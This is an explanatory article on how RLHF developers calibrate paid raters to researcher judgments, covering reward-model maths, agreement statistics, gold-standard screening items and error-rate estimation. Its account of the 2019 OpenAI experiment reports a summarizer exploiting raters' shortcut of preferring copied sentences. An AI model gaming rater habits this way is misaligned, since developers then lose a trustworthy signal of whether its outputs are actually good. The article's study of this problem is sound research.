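# Calibrating human raters to developer judgments in AI training

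## How rater judgments train a model, and the early mismatch with researchers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for tasks where a reader can recognise a good result but nobody can write a formula for one, such as summarising an article or answering a question helpfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a machine's goal from preferences between behaviours instead of hand-written numerical rewards. For commercial language models, paid raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers) supply those preferences by comparing, ranking or scoring outputs.

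Developers often give raters instructions, show them examples, test them, and drop those whose answers are too far off. Calibration is any procedure of this kind that brings raters' judgments closer to the developer standard, meaning whatever the developer wants rewarded. (The term doesn't refer here to the accuracy of stated probabilities.) The usual reference point is a researcher label, a judgment on the same task by the staff who design the training. Researchers at OpenAI put far more work into calibration after finding in a 2019 experiment that they and their raters wanted different things.

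### From a choice to a training signal

A rater sees a prompt, such as a long Reddit post that needs a summary, and picks the best of two or more outputs from the model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first tried marks out of ten. They switched to choices because good raters used the scale differently from each other, and marks drifted during training as raters got used to the model's changing output. Raters could also cheat easily. If most marks were 7 or 8, a rater who barely read the outputs could enter those numbers and pass the quality filter.

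People cannot judge every output that a model produces in training. The 2019 runs went through two million outputs, against at most 60,000 human choices. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to choices. It puts the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at

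P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives A 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

Training then adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made look as probable as possible. For two outputs, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) as the average over all comparisons of

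−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability above. Suppose A leads by 1. If the rater picks A, the loss is about 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is about 1.31, and the next update pulls A's reward down and B's up. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four outputs at a time, so as to spread the cost of reading a long prompt, and put four terms in the denominator instead of two.

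Training on this loss raises the reward for the summary the rater picked relative to the other one, whether the rater picked the better summary or just the longer one, because the loss includes no separate measure of quality.

In the last stage the main model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the full reward for an output y to a prompt x is

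R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the output under the model in training, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, the model produced ungrammatical strings of cheerful words.

With the penalty, training still moves the model toward higher reward, but less far. At the optimum, each output's probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. The 2019 team scaled its rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and set β at 0.1 for news summaries. If one output scores one standard deviation above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore grows by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the team measured a significant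 gap in a controlled test on a smaller model. But the arithmetic shows how a slight, steady habit among raters can come to dominate a model's behavior.

Some later developers skip the separate reward model and fit the main model directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 among the models trained with this method. The comparisons contain the same information whether or not developers use a reward model.

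### Where the developer's view enters

The developer shapes the raters' choices before any of them reach the reward model, so the reward does not reflect the raters' opinions alone.

Written instructions are the most visible way for developers to convey their judgments to raters. In the 2019 sentiment task, raters were told to pick the most positive and happy continuation of a story, but to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The second rule was a decision about what the model should not write, and had little to do with happiness. A coding error showed how strongly this rule had shaped the reward. The error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty while the researchers were asleep, and they discovered it only after training had finished. The model had optimized for the lowest-rated text that still read as natural English, and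 it quickly began producing only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent.

Ziegler and colleagues gave their labeling contractor about 100 comparisons that they had answered themselves. They note that the instructions do not completely define the task because raters also learned from such examples, so part of the developers' standard was not written into the instructions.

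A company can also select raters by testing them and keeping those who give the expected answers. This moves the labels toward its standard even if no rater changes their mind. Once work is under way, raters ask about cases that the instructions left open, and the answers settle those cases according to the developer's judgment.

How much discretion raters have is debatable. Chalkidis says they have substantial discretion, but also describes their behaviour as heavily "groomed" by guidelines and onboarding. In 2019, this guidance was light enough that raters followed their own judgment rather than the researchers'.

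### The 2019 experiment

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a story in a positive tone, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the raters. Because the summarizing models used new labels collected during training, Scale had to return answers within about half an hour.

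For the story tasks, only 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model that raters preferred to the untrained one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. The summary tasks took 60,000 comparisons and ran into problems.

The researchers' low agreement with the raters was a warning sign. When choosing among four outputs, where guessing alone would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. According to the paper's main text, they agreed with the raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, and Kaufmann and colleagues repeat those numbers. But a table in the paper's appendix lists 38% and 46% as the rates at which two raters agreed with each other, and gives researcher–rater agreement as 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries, both plus or minus 5 points.

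The appendix is probably safer to rely on, since it gives all the pairings with their margins of error. By either set of figures, the researchers agreed with the raters about 14 to 23 percentage points less often than with one another. If the appendix is right, though, raters judging summaries matched each other more often (46%) than they matched the researchers (38%), so the mismatch may have come from a standard the raters shared, not just from carelessness. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 100 tasks, each labeled by two researchers.

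The finished summarizer mostly copied, which showed what the raters had rewarded. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, while human-written reference summaries did so about 1% of the time for Reddit and 3% for news. Raters still preferred the model's summaries to the human ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the trained model's summaries, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

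Part of the mismatch came from the task. The researchers had asked raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model trained only on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. The researchers also instructed raters to penalise news summaries for any quotation that did not appear verbatim in the article, and the quickest way to apply that rule is to look for matching text.

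That explains why raters would prefer true summaries to false ones, but not why they would prefer copied text to a sound human summary. The researchers attributed the second preference to how the raters worked. In *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), an OpenAI post about the same project, they wrote that they found the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They argued that raters want to work quickly and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". In the paper, they wrote more cautiously that the model "may be exploiting" simple habits of this kind. They reported no direct observation of raters at work, so the shortcut is an inference from the raters' choices.

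It is plausible, given how the contractor checked quality. Scale AI says it took tasks on which several trusted raters had nearly all agreed, hid them among the real ones, and filtered out anyone who did badly on them. This check catches guessing but not a habit that the trusted raters share. The company also had workers redo a small sample of the researchers' own labels every day, with an alert if quality fell. It did find one shortcut in the description task, where the longest option was right so often that a rater could pass by always choosing it, and it added test items on which the longest option was wrong. Copying was not corrected in time. Ziegler and colleagues concede that they failed to detect and penalise it, and blame the fast turnaround, which meant that a bad rater's answers could already be in the reward model before anyone noticed.

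Later work at OpenAI weakens part of the complaint against the raters. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues again found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. This time the researchers checked the cases by hand and generally agreed with the raters, so the reference summaries for news seem not to have been very good. On Reddit, the 2019 raters had preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary for 97% of posts, whereas the 2020 raters judged simple copying to be poor. The case for a real mismatch in 2019 therefore rests mainly on Reddit, though the two Reddit results are not strictly comparable, because the later team also filtered the posts and restricted the length of the reference summaries.

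Ordinary evaluation would have hidden all this, because the same pool of raters both trained the model and judged it, and they rated it excellent. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the model has learned to satisfy the raters but doesn't show whether their judgments capture what the developer cares about, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in the labeling. The researchers routinely judged the model themselves in private, but they were uneasy about publishing evaluations of their own system and reported only the accuracy check.

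Stiennon and colleagues later resolved the dilemma in favour of the researchers. They defined the task as producing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and stayed in close, continuous contact with the raters to keep their ratings in line with those judgments.

### What developers have disclosed since

Most of what outsiders know about calibration comes from the first few years of this work. Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, read the public documentation for six families of language models from five companies, up to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. He looked for answers to ten questions about each family, including how the developer hires, selects and prepares its raters.

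| Model family | Fullest account of raters | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 2022: about 40 contractors, with their demographics; screening partly on agreement with the developers | GPT-4 to GPT-5: nothing further |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2022: US-based crowdworkers, chosen for how much they produced; no filter on agreement | Claude 3 and 4: a general statement that outside platforms manage the workers |
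| Llama (Meta) | 2023: tests of writing and of fit with the guidelines, perhaps only for people who wrote model answers | Llama 3 and 4: nothing on selection |
| Gemini (Google) | 2023: broad statements on diversity and good practice | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing on hiring or preparation | Nothing |

Close calibration was never universal. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to get more diverse data.

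Chalkidis conjectures that companies are silent because they want to guard their methods from competitors, because their reports now focus more on new capabilities and benchmark results, and because developers increasingly rely on feedback and training data from other models, which leaves less human labeling to describe. The survey is one person's reading of public documents and may have missed relevant details deep in an appendix. A company that publishes nothing about selecting raters may also still select them. For Claude 4 and GPT-5, among the newest models in the survey, Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain how they use the ratings they collect from people in training.

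## Measuring agreement between researchers and raters

Stiennon and colleagues cited two agreement rates as evidence that closer contact with raters had worked. On a subset of comparisons, raters picked the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on how the team counted ties, which comparisons it sampled, and how often people would agree by guessing.

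### Raw agreement and ties

Raw agreement is the simplest measure:

A = (tasks on which both people give the same answer) / (tasks that both people answered)

The two people must work independently. Researcher–rater agreement and inter-rater agreement are both raw agreement, computed for different pairs of people.

Ties complicate the measurement of agreement. Raters in the 2020 project used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. To calculate agreement, the team looked only at which summary each person preferred and dropped any comparison on which either person was indifferent.

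Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, included ties when they measured agreement. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Its raters chose among five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". When one person chose the neutral option and the other did not, the team counted half an agreement.

Suppose two people judge the same 100 comparisons. Both pick a winner on 60 of them, and they pick the same one 45 times. One picks a winner and the other calls a tie on another 30, and both call a tie on the last 10. Under the 2020 rule, they agree on 45 of 60, or 75%. Under WebGPT's rule, they score 45 + 15 + 10 out of 100, or 70%, assuming that two ties count as full agreement. A stricter rule with no half marks would give 55%.

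Dropping ties probably also removes many of the comparisons between outputs of similar quality, where people would disagree most if they had to choose. Raters in the 2019 experiment had to choose one of four outputs, however similar they were. Some of the apparent improvement between 2019 and 2020 could therefore come from dropping ties.

### Correcting for chance

Someone who picks at random between two outputs will match a researcher half the time, but with four outputs the figure is a quarter. Raw rates from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that the best-known corrections all use one formula:

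corrected agreement = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the agreement expected by chance. The top line is the agreement that the two people achieved beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most they could have achieved. The coefficients differ in what they assume about guessing. The simplest, called S, assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often, so E is 1 divided by the number of options. Cohen's kappa assumes that each person guesses in the proportions in which they actually used the options:

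E = p₁(1)p₂(1) + p₁(2)p₂(2) + … + p₁(k)p₂(k)

where p₁(c) is the share of items that the first person put in category c, p₂(c) is the same for the second person, and k is the number of categories.

In Artstein and Poesio's example, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. Assuming uniform guessing, the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.5, and the chance-corrected agreement is 0.40. Kappa instead estimates E from each person's own label rates, which gives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and a corrected agreement of 0.35.

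The choice of how to model chance matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of utterances are statements, two people guessing at random in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time, so a raw agreement rate of 90% is slightly worse than chance. The same problem arises when raters flag harmful outputs in a mostly harmless set. Comparisons mostly avoid it if the interface shuffles the order of the outputs, because each position then holds the best output about equally often, which makes uniform guessing a fair model of chance.

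The table applies the uniform correction to the OpenAI figures. For 2019, it uses the researcher–rater agreement rates in the main text of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The paper's appendix gives conflicting rates of 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries, which would produce corrected values of 0.25 and 0.17.

| Pair | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, two researchers | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
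| 2019, researcher and rater, sentiment | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| 2019, researcher and rater, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| 2020, two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2020, researcher and rater | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| WebGPT, researcher and rater | 2, plus ties | 74% | at most 0.48 |

Researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time in 2019 and 73% in 2020, but after correcting for chance, the two levels of agreement are about the same. Corrected agreement between researchers and raters rose a lot, from between 0.17 and 0.28 to 0.54.

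The tasks were different, though. In 2019 people chose among four outputs from a model that had not yet learned from feedback, and one of the tasks was continuing stories. In 2020 they chose between two Reddit summaries from a model already trained on human-written summaries. The correction accounts only for guessing. The researchers' agreement with each other barely changed, which is some reason to think that the tasks were similarly difficult and that the raters moved closer to the researchers' judgments. But the newer task may still have been easier for raters in particular.

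Assuming uniform guessing also inflates the result when the options include some that nobody would choose. If one of four outputs is obvious gibberish, people are choosing among three. Guessing would then give 33% agreement, and a raw rate of 60% would correct to 0.40 instead of 0.47.

Textbooks often set a minimum acceptable value for these coefficients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. Neither OpenAI's raters nor its researchers would have met the 0.6 threshold in 2020. Artstein and Poesio say the required level depends on the purpose of the study, which seems more sensible here. For a subjective choice between two summaries, the researchers' agreement with each other is a more useful benchmark than a fixed threshold.

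### Patchy and graded ratings

Cohen's kappa is built for two people who have labeled the same items. Rating projects seldom produce data like that. The 2020 team usually collected one label per comparison to get through as many as possible, so only some items overlapped, and different pairs of raters shared different items. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

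α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Any number of raters can take part, and an item with only one rating drops out of the calculation.

In Krippendorff's first example, two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so two labels drawn at random from this pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Meg and Owen differed on 0.4 of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. Their 60% agreement is hardly better than shuffled labels would give. The uniform correction, which assumes both labels are equally likely, would give 0.20.

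Alpha can also count small disagreements less than large ones. The analyst chooses how to calculate the squared distance between two ratings, and Dₒ and Dₑ are averages of those distances. In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and twelve items, alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the categories are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. On WebGPT's scale, graded distances would make "A much better" versus "A better" a small disagreement and "A much better" versus "B much better" a large one.

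A graded alpha isn't always the right choice for training data. Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" before training, so their reward model learned only which answer won or that the two had tied. A graded alpha would have given credit for distinctions that were removed before training.

### Which comparisons were counted

Stiennon and colleagues took their main agreement rates from comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, because the researchers had labeled more of these than of any other kind. Their appendix gives rates for two other sets of comparisons. The margins are one standard error, and a dash marks a rate the paper does not give for that set.

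| Comparisons | Researcher–rater | Two raters | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both summaries from the 1.3B model | 77% ± 2 | – | 73% ± 4 |
| Reward model's training data | 73% ± 3 | 72% | – |
| Final tests against human-written summaries | 73% ± 3 | 73% ± 2 | – |

Raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time on the data used to train the reward model, four points below the headline figure. This estimate is an average across raters, weighted by how much each rater labeled.

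Agreement varied much more with the difficulty of the comparison. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two varied samples from one model trained by reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a model's sample and the human-written summary. After correction for chance, those rates are 0.30 and 0.60, so the same people can look twice as consistent on one batch as on another. For raters, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

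When researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that discussion can settle most disagreements about summaries. The agreement rate doesn't show whether one person pointed out a fact the other had missed or one of them gave way. Either way, the judgments are no longer independent, so the 95% shouldn't be compared with the 77%.

For WebGPT, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones. Researchers and raters agreed 74% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers did not report margins of error. A single rater's agreement rate on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a set of this size can identify a rater who is guessing but can't reliably distinguish one at 70% from one at 78%.

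### How raters can beat the researchers at matching researchers

It sounds odd that a rater could agree with researchers more often than they agree with each other, but a simple model of noisy judgment allows it. Assume that each comparison has one correct answer under a standard that everyone is trying to apply. A researcher gives that answer with probability a, and a rater gives it with probability r. With two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

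A = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) = ½ + ½(2a − 1)(2r − 1)

The chance-corrected agreement between a researcher and a rater is then (2a − 1)(2r − 1), where each factor measures how far that person's accuracy is above guessing. For two researchers, it is (2a − 1)².

In the 2020 figures, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives (2a − 1)² = 0.46, so a researcher's accuracy, a, is about 0.84. Researchers and raters agreed 77% of the time, which gives (2a − 1)(2r − 1) = 0.54, so a rater's accuracy, r, is about 0.90. If these accuracies are right, a rater will match a researcher more often than another researcher does, because the rater makes fewer errors than the second researcher.

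An "error" in this model is any departure from the common standard, including personal taste. One researcher may care a little more about brevity and another about detail. A rater who has learned from both researchers' feedback could develop preferences between theirs, and so agree with each researcher more than the researchers agree with each other. The raters also had more practice, since the researchers did the task only occasionally after data collection began.

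Under the model, a rater who always gave the standard answer would match an individual researcher only 84% of the time, because the researcher would be wrong on the rest. If a screening test required 90% agreement with one researcher's labels on comparisons like these, raters would have to reproduce some of that researcher's mistakes to pass.

The evidence that the raters were more accurate than the researchers is weak. The four-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 4.5 points if the two estimates are independent. Approximate 95% intervals run from 73% to 81% for researcher–rater agreement and from 65% to 81% for agreement among researchers. If the researchers' true rate of agreement with each other were 77%, one standard error higher, both groups would be 87% accurate. If it were 69%, the raters' accuracy would be 94%. In their introduction, Stiennon and colleagues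 claim only that researcher–rater agreement is "nearly as high" as agreement among researchers.

The model assumes that people's errors are independent and that every comparison is equally hard. Neither is likely to be quite true. Suppose half the comparisons are so easy that everybody gets them right and the other half are coin tosses. Average accuracy is 75%, and two people agree 75% of the time. Anyone who put that 75% into the formula would infer an accuracy of 85%. More generally, shared errors add a term to the equation:

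A = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2c

where c is the covariance between one person being right and the other being right. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) also gives an expression for the agreement of two judges whose errors are correlated. When c is positive, people agree more often than their accuracy warrants, whether because they struggle with the same comparisons or because they make the same mistakes.

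A result from Stiennon and colleagues (2020) allows a rough check of the simple model, in which people's errors are independent. On training comparisons with enough overlapping labels, taking the majority answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers are each right 83% of the time, the model predicts that any two of them will agree 72% of the time. A majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time and would match a researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed. If everyone instead agreed on the easy comparisons and guessed at random on the rest, a majority vote would not have raised agreement. The match suggests that much of the raters' disagreement was independent noise, though it could be partly luck, since the paper gives no margin of error for the increase.

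### Detecting a view that only the raters share

Independent noise is fairly harmless because it averages out over many labels, but the reward model will learn a habit that raters share. Researchers can use the noise model to tell the two apart.

Let x = 2a − 1 and y = 2r − 1. If everyone applies the same standard and makes independent errors, corrected agreement is x² between researchers, y² between raters, and xy between a researcher and a rater. Since xy lies between x² and y² (or equals both), researcher–rater agreement cannot be the lowest of the three under these assumptions. If it is the lowest, people are applying different standards or their errors are not independent.

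If raters follow a standard of their own, which gives the same answer as the researchers' on a share q of comparisons, agreement within each group is unchanged, but researcher–rater agreement falls to xy(2q − 1). For example, if everyone applies their own group's standard correctly 90% of the time and the two standards coincide on 70% of comparisons, two members of the same group agree 82% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agree only 63% of the time.

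If raters agree with one another much more than they agree with researchers, they may share a view that the researchers don't. The same gap can also appear when raters are more accurate than researchers, but then researchers would agree with one another even less than they agree with raters. Telling these cases apart requires all three agreement rates, measured on the same comparisons.

The product calculation also works for four options if wrong answers are spread evenly. Applied to the 2019 appendix figures for agreement within each group, it predicts 47% researcher–rater agreement on sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues measured 44%, give or take 5 points, so noisy raters are enough to explain the disagreement. On Reddit summaries, the calculation predicts 52%, but they measured 38%. That shortfall is more than twice its likely standard error, and it appears on a task where the trained model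 learned to copy.

The later projects show no such gap. Researcher–rater and inter-rater agreement were within a percentage point of each other in the 2020 training data and final tests, and in WebGPT. This suggests that most raters did not share a habit that set them apart from the researchers. A split among raters is harder to detect from these rates. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, they will disagree with each other as well as with the researchers, and both rates will be lower, as they would be if the raters were careless.

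### Agreement on a mistaken standard

The calculations so far take the common standard for granted. If each "correct" answer is replaced with its opposite, a becomes 1 − a and r becomes 1 − r, but the formula gives the same agreement. A group that is right 84% of the time therefore has the same agreement rate as one that is wrong 84% of the time. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for showing that labels capture the truth.

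Stiennon and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that judging a summary involves an "arbitrary decision" about how to trade length against coverage. Their feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the advantage that their 6.7-billion-parameter model had over one trained only on human-written summaries. A reader who wanted the shortest usable summary might have chosen differently. That reader's objection would not have lowered the agreement between researchers and raters if both groups had settled on the same trade-off.

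WebGPT's researchers asked raters to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or backed by a reliable source, not whether it was true. They did not require raters to research the facts independently because that would have been difficult and subjective. A researcher and a rater could therefore agree that a claim was well supported even when the source was wrong.

Nakano and colleagues were concerned that their detailed criteria might not match those of real users. For one evaluation, a comparison with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, they hired new raters who had never seen the full instructions and gave them a much shorter set. They still considered the evaluation by their trained raters more meaningful, partly because minimal instructions make it harder to know what criteria people are using. That preference is reasonable for a team that needs consistent labels, but it favours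 the developer's criteria over those of the people who will read the answers. A high agreement rate between researchers and raters cannot justify that choice.

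## Gold-standard items and screening tests

To check whether raters match their judgments, developers usually use gold-standard items, which are tasks with a reference answer fixed in advance. A rater's score on these items is raw agreement, measured against an answer key instead of another person's answers. Developers can use gold items to test applicants and train new raters. They can also hide the items among ordinary tasks to detect raters who have stopped reading.

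### Writing the answer key

Whoever writes the answer key sets the standard raters must meet. Scale AI's trusted raters supplied the answers in 2019, so the key could have reflected their shared habits. Researchers who want raters to match their own judgments have to write the answers themselves, but they often disagree with each other.

When the people labeling gold-standard items disagree, they can discuss each item until they agree, take a vote, or use the median if the answer is a score. Or they can discard every item they disagree about, as *BenchPreS* (2026) did. That benchmark tests whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit. Three annotators labeled each case without seeing the researchers' intended answers, and *BenchPreS* kept only the cases on which all three agreed. It dropped, for example, cases where one annotator might think a distinctive formatting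 style made a formal message easier to read and another might find it inappropriate. *BenchPreS* tests models, but anyone who picks test items for raters also has to decide how to handle disagreement.

Suppose each researcher gives the right answer to a two-way comparison 84% of the time, which is about what the 2020 team's 73% agreement rate implies, and that their errors are independent. If one researcher writes the answer key, 16% of its answers are wrong. A majority vote of three researchers reduces that to 7%. If the three keep only the items on which they are unanimous, fewer than 1% of the answers are wrong, but they lose 40% of the items. In practice they would mostly lose the hardest ones, since people disagree most about close calls, and the remaining items would test how well raters handle easy comparisons.

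### Gold as a lesson

Crowdsourcing companies, which split large jobs into small tasks for many online workers, were using gold items long before OpenAI trained language models on human ratings. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes a system at CrowdFlower, one such company. Instant feedback on gold items could correct workers who were trying to do the job but had misread what the customer wanted. Workers who clicked through as fast as they could were banned for low scores on the gold items.

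The workers judged whether products matched a search query on a retailer's website. For the query "iphone", a phone counted as matching and a phone case did not. Experts at the retailer had already judged the gold results. Workers first trained on 20 gold results and were paid only if they passed. After that, they saw five gold results for every 20 ordinary ones. Workers who misjudged a gold result saw the correct answer and the reason for it, and those who misjudged too many were warned and then blocked. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 149 did the training and 116 passed.

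Le and colleagues tested whether the mix of answers in the gold set affected workers' judgments. "Not matching" was the right answer for 83% of the ordinary results. The team gave five groups of workers gold sets in which "not matching" was right for 8%, 23%, 47%, 56% or 84% of the items. Workers' average accuracy rose steadily with that share, from 69% to 79%, but someone who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83%. When the team took a majority vote of the workers who judged each result, the 47% mix gave the highest accuracy, 87.7%, compared with 85% for the gold set that mirrored the real proportions.

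Le and colleagues conclude that gold items shouldn't predispose workers toward any answer, because workers quickly notice which one is usually right. Their evidence is modest, since they ran each mix of answers once and between 17 and 37 workers passed the training in each group. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 600 results, so the gap between 87.7% and 85% would be 16 results.

When raters compare two outputs, the developer can shuffle the order so that position is not a clue to the correct answer. Shuffling does not remove other clues, such as length, which Scale AI had to correct for in 2019.

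Developers can also keep the gold items hidden and give no feedback. Raters then learn nothing from them, but their scores on these items are a cleaner measure of how they treat ordinary work. Le and colleagues cite an earlier movie-rating project that used hidden gold to estimate each worker's error rate. Weighting workers' answers by those rates raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes an approach that showed workers the gold openly. Workers drew boxes around objects in images, and the number of boxes needed varied a lot between images. The final version of the approach improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7% over the baseline.

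### How gold items mislead

Reasonable raters can fail a screening test because of ambiguous items. Suppose 20 of a test's 50 items are so close that a sensible person could choose either answer. A rater who gets 90% of the clear items right and matches the answer key on half of the close ones will score 37 out of 50 on average, or 74%. If the cutoff is 75%, that rater will fail more often than not, even though only their score on the clear items is real evidence of their ability.

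Easy items have the opposite problem, because almost everybody passes them. Suppose careful raters get an easy item right 98% of the time and careless ones 92%, while on a harder item they score 85% and 65%. A test would need nearly three times as many of the easy items to separate the two groups equally well. Easy items can still identify someone who is guessing at random, but they are a poor test of whether a rater shares the researchers' view of a difficult trade-off, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

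Raters can also learn to recognise gold items. Le and colleagues warn that this happens when workers return to a task and see the same items repeatedly, and their study used only items that had never appeared on a crowdsourcing platform. If each gold set held 150 results, as the percentages in their paper suggest, a worker who saw 20 in training and then five for every 20 ordinary results would still run out of new gold items after about 520 ordinary results. A rater who recognises the gold items can take care over them and rush the rest, and the score will then overstate the quality of the work.

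A developer can make more items with little effort by taking a good output and planting a mistake in it, such as a wrong date in a summary. The person who planted the mistake knows the answer, and few raters would dispute it. But this works only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, and in 2019 nobody had planned to test for copying.

Errors in the answer key do the most damage when the gold items are open, meaning that raters see the keyed answer and the reason for it. If 10% of the keyed answers are wrong, a rater who is always right scores 90% and is given a wrong answer, with a reason for it, on the other 10%. A rater who accepts these corrections will repeat the mistakes on ordinary tasks, where they enter the training data. Developers can look for gold items that their strongest raters keep missing, but they still have to read each one, because a wrong key and a misunderstanding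 shared by all the raters produce the same pattern of answers.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Raters' accuracy can be estimated without gold items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, which contain measurement errors that nobody can check against a true answer.

Three raters are enough to show why it works. Suppose that on two-way comparisons A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. After the correction for guessing, those rates become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If errors are independent, each corrected rate is again the product of the two raters' margins over guessing. Multiplying A's two rates and dividing by the third leaves A's margin squared:

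0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's margin is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

Dawid and Skene's model is more general. It handles any number of categories, and it gives each rater a table of error rates, e[k, c], the probability that the rater answers k when the truth is c. A rater who often misses violent content but never flags harmless text would have a high error rate in one cell and a low one in another. The true answers and the error rates are both unknown, so the method alternates between them. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, sets out the two steps:

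1. Use the current error rates to estimate how probable each answer is for each task.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's error rates.

The software repeats the steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

In the example, suppose A prefers the first output and B and C prefer the second. A majority vote goes to the second. If the two outputs were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of the first are

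(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.96

This gives the first output a 49% chance of being better, so A's vote counts almost as much as the other two combined.

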